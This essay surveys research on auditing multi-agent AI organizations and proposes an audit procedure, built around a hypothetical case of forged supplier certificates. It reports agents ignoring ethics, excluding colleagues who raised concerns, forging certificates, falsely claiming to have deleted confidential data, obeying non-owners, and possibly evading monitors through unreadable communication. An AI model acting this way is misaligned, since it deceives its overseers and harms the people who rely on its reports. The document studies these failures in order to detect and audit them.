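Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team. Organizations built on GPT-5-Mini were much less effective than single agents, partly because their members often failed to send emails in the right format. When the researchers judged the GPT models by OpenAI's published rules instead of Anthropic's, a gap appeared in only some scenarios. So organizations don't always behave worse than single agents, but a good result for one agent is weak evidence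 of how a team of the same agents will behave.

The transcripts suggest why. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Neither saw the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, compared with 20% for the system a single agent built. In the consultancy, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections tended to ignore ethics. Some left colleagues off their emails after those colleagues raised ethical concerns.

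Peer review failed in the software teams, where the reviewers were as lax as A. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies that differed in structure, size, roles and email links, and found that these features mattered much less than how many agents had prompts telling them to ignore ethics. Upgrading the model helped, except in the news task. They suggest adding agents to monitor the others, but leave this to future work.

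The study covers only two kinds of work, and all five models came out in 2025. In the software tasks, the researchers deliberately made it impossible to meet both goals. They also compared two set-ups built on one model, not two ways of dividing one organization into agents, so the results don't show that an audit by memory and an audit by model would disagree. The news recommender shows how they might. If one agent wrote both the documentation and the code, it broke its own promise. If two agents wrote them, each may have done its own job consistently, and the fault lies in how someone split the work.

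Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a similar small-scale result, in which a simulated organization drifted into keeping false records but a single agent in the same scenario did not. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues more generally that safety often doesn't carry over from members to groups. A group may fail to accept correction even when every member accepts it, and it may have dangerous abilities that no member has.

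### Finding the agent at fault

After a failure, developers want to know which agent caused it and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could work this out from logs. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems, and three experts agreed on an answer for each. The answer is the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success if every later step had also been right.

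The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for identifying the responsible step was right only 14.2% of the time. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while reading it step by step worked better for finding the step. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across failures. Over all the failures of one hand-built system, every method blamed the same agent most often, as did the experts.

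Some of the difficulty arose because the logs contained what agents produced but not what they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* adds the inputs and details of how each system was set up. With full logs, one method identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%, compared with about 54% and 17% with outputs only. Rerunning the system to check suspected errors raised accuracy on the step to 33.3%.

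Better logs can't resolve a disagreement about what counts as the right answer. Suppose B forged its certificate before C did. Under the rule in Who&When, B is responsible, because honest behaviour from that point on would have prevented the damage. Under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, A is responsible instead, if its job was to check certificates. If we have to name an agent instead of a component, both rules give {A,B} under the memory division. Under the model division, the Who&When rule gives {B,C} and the other gives A. A coarse division can also make a tool look more accurate than it is, because a tool can't name the wrong agent if the whole organization counts as one.

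*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) doubts that most failures have a single correct explanation. Three experts independently read 289 logs and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of how to do the task. In one example, an analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts their decision to start with code.

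In and colleagues keep every step the experts marked, with the reasons for it, and rank the steps by how many experts chose them, instead of forcing the experts to agree. Language models did much better by this standard. On a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model reproduces the experts' ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44 on hand-built systems and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random guesses. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made the models look worse by allowing only one answer. This is probably part of the explanation, but when only one expert marked a step, that expert may have been wrong or the other two may have missed it.

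Newer tools can blame more than one part of a system for a failure. *VerifyMAS* (2026) can name several agents, but only from a list that someone supplies. *POIROT* (2026) can blame any combination of seven components, including hardware and a human, which gives 128 possible answers. Blaming combinations of components suits an unsettled division better, because an investigator can blame two components together without implying that they form an agent.

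Researchers can also create failures whose cause they already know. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, made by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. But this method would miss a case like the forged certificates. Once B has forged a certificate, adding C's forgery doesn't change the outcome, so the test would discard it.

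### What agents report about themselves

Auditors might also ask the agents what happened, though *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives good reasons not to rely on the answers. In the study, twenty researchers interacted with six agents for two weeks, often trying to make them misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memories and their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions.

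Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners or disclosed sensitive information to them. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't, for instance by claiming to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. Another agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret without properly checking that the secret was gone.

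The researchers were looking for examples, so the study can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. The agents also withstood some attacks. For example, they refused to help with email spoofing. Still, one clear example is enough to show that an agent's report of its own work needs checking against the state of the system.

Shapira and colleagues also warn against confusing the identity someone displays with the authority they have. If a message to B carries the name of a manager at South, the log needs to show which account sent it and what that account could authorise. The agents in the study could edit the files containing their own instructions, so an auditor would also need to know which version of those files was in force at each step. Otherwise the auditor might judge B's forgery by instructions that B received, or wrote for itself, a day later.

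### Lessons from group accounts

Financial auditors have long dealt with companies that control other companies. Under IFRS 10, an international accounting standard, a parent company reports on itself and every company it controls as if they were one. It controls another company if it has power over the activities that most affect that company's results, its own returns vary with those results, and it can use its power to influence its returns. Owning most of the votes usually gives control, but a smaller stake can be enough if the remaining votes are spread among many shareholders.

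Dealings inside the group cancel out. If one subsidiary sells goods to another for €100,000 and the goods are still in the buyer's warehouse, the group has made no sale. An auditor of an AI organization could treat evidence the same way. A's file contains two certificates, one from B and one from C. Under the memory division, B's certificate comes from inside the agent that approved the purchase, so only C's comes from outside. Under the model division, both come from the same outside agent. Either way, the purchase had only one independent certificate.

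A test of control also helps establish who must answer for a component. South can rewrite B's instructions and switch it off, so South controls B even though B writes to North's memory. This is true under both divisions, so the test identifies the company that controls B but not the agent B belongs to.

Under ISA 600, the international standard on group audits, one auditor is responsible for the opinion on the group's combined accounts, even if other firms examine parts of the group. Under the revised version, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2023, that auditor also decides how to divide the group for the audit. A part can be a company, a business unit, a function or some combination, and it needn't match the legal structure.

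The auditor also tolerates smaller errors in each part than in the whole, because errors can add up. If five subsidiaries each overstate their profit by €300,000 and the limit for the group is €1 million, none exceeds the limit alone, but together they do. Similarly, five AI components could each relax a safety margin slightly and together relax it too much.

The comparison with accounting is weaker for the organization as a whole. A group's revenue is the sum of its members' revenues after accountants remove internal dealings. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that we can't add up the conduct of separate agents this way, so an auditor has to test the whole organization as well.

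### An audit procedure

The following procedure combines these practices. It is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. Set the scope. Include every component that exchanged information with the ones under investigation, whichever company runs it.
2. Log each action and handoff below the level of any candidate agent. Record which component acted, its model version and instructions, what it received and produced, and whose authority it used. Count reading from or writing to shared memory as a handoff.
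3. List the admissible divisions, with the detector and settings behind each one, before working out who would benefit from them.
4. Test the components one at a time, every group that counts as an agent under some admissible division, and the whole organization.
5. Repeat the findings under each division, without switching between divisions partway through a finding.
6. Report which findings stay the same and which change, and name the division behind each verdict that changes.
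7. Have a named person take responsibility for the conclusions about fault.

Logging has to come first because nobody can reconstruct the records later. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, proposes that regulators require a record at every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Srinivasan argues that without these records, a claimant could hardly prove which agent in a chain across several companies caused the harm, and a court would have no basis for dividing the fault.

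This proposal needs a small change if the division is unsettled. The log should record B and C as separate components, because investigators can combine them afterwards but can't consider them separately if the log attributes both forgeries to "the vetting agent". It is therefore safer to record too much detail about who acted than too little.

The tests should resemble real use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends starting with a few agents in a closed environment and gradually making it more realistic. Testers can remove an agent, corrupt a message or supply contradictory results to see whether the rest of the system contains the fault or makes it worse. They can also add known errors to the work that human overseers review and count how many the overseers miss. The same report notes that even the boundary of the system under test is hard to define, because agents and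 the links between them can change during use.

Even a complete log and a good set of tests may not establish the cause of a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one log can support several causal explanations and advises keeping a person responsible for consequential decisions about fault. That person should also explain why the evidence favours one explanation over another, because a signature alone adds little.

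### The forged certificates again

For the two tied divisions, the auditors need to test A, B, C, {A,B}, {B,C} and the whole organization. They don't need to test {A,C} as a separate group because it isn't an agent under either division.

Auditors could give A a forged certificate and see whether it detects the forgery. To test {A,B}, they could run A with and without B's entries in its memory and compare its approvals. To test {B,C}, they could give both components the same 100 suppliers, none of which has a valid certificate. Suppose B and C each forge certificates for ten suppliers. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect about one supplier to be on both lists. If nine were on both, the two copies would probably share a flaw.

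The audit report might contain these findings, where "independent" means coming from a different agent:

| Finding | Memory division | Model division | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approved the part without checking | True | True | No |
| B and C each forged a certificate | True | True | No |
| The approval had only one independent certificate behind it | True | True | No |
| B's vetting was independent of the purchase decision | False | True | Yes |
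| C's vetting was an independent check on B's | True | False | Yes |

The last two findings matter if a contract or rule requires independent agents. For most other purposes, the test results are enough, since they show whether B and C fail together and whether B's entries affect A's approvals.

The companies can start repairs before anyone resolves the last two rows. North can require A to verify certificates with their issuers, and the tests can show whether it is also worth cutting B's link to A's memory or retraining the model behind B and C. The audit wouldn't settle who owes the disputed €200,000, but North could no longer deny that A skipped the check, and South could no longer blame the forgeries on one faulty copy.

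### Cost and privacy

Repeating the findings under another division costs little because it uses the same logs, but running the tests is expensive. Shen and colleagues ran each software task 50 times because language models don't behave the same way every time. At that rate, the six tests in the certificates case would take 300 runs for each scenario. Testing every group that can be formed from ten components would take 51,150 runs, so auditors have to limit the tests to groups that some admissible division treats as agents.

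Reading the logs may cost even more. The three experts who worked for In and colleagues spent about 346 hours on 289 logs, and at that pace 300 runs would take them about 360 hours. Auditors would need automated tools to look for patterns, while people read a sample of the logs and every case that might lead to a serious accusation. A company could reasonably keep the full procedure for decisions that could cause a lot of damage, such as buying safety-critical parts, and use simpler checks for decisions such as buying office supplies.

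Detailed logs also contain customer records, prices and trade secrets. North won't want South to read what it pays other suppliers, and South may want to keep its vetting instructions private. But leaving out the components' inputs would make the logs much less useful. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, removing only the inputs reduced accuracy at finding the step from 30% to 19%.

Less detailed information is enough for some purposes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. But to explain a single bad purchase, investigators may need to know exactly what A read before it approved the part. North and South could deposit sealed logs with an independent auditor. The auditor would open them only for an agreed test or after an incident, and would give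 each company the findings without the other's data.

Monitoring can also make the logs less reliable. The same report warns that if training pressures agents to avoid a monitor's objections, they may start communicating in ways that people can't read. It recommends that developers not use the monitor's scores or the content of messages between agents as training signals.

### Who chooses the divisions

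After an accident, each company would want the auditors to use the division that lowers its own bill. Before an accident, both companies may prefer whatever division lets every agent pass its tests. For example, the organization that built the news recommender could have passed an audit that tested the author of the documentation without running the ranking code.

Companies have exploited accounting boundaries for similar reasons. Enron, an American energy company, kept large debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships it did not consolidate. In November 2001 it had to restate several years of accounts to include some of these partnerships, and it filed for bankruptcy the following month.

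Letting the auditor choose the divisions would be safer, as ISA 600 does for the parts of a corporate group. Companies could propose further divisions and give evidence for them, but couldn't remove any from the list. The auditor would also have to test the individual components and the whole organization, whatever the detector returned, so that no choice of division could leave either out of the audit.

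Companies usually pay for their own audits, however, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again may rule out a division as inadmissible because it is awkward for the company. The audit report should therefore list the divisions that the auditor rejected, with the reasons and the detector's settings. The auditor should also keep the logs so that a regulator can ask someone else to repeat the analysis.
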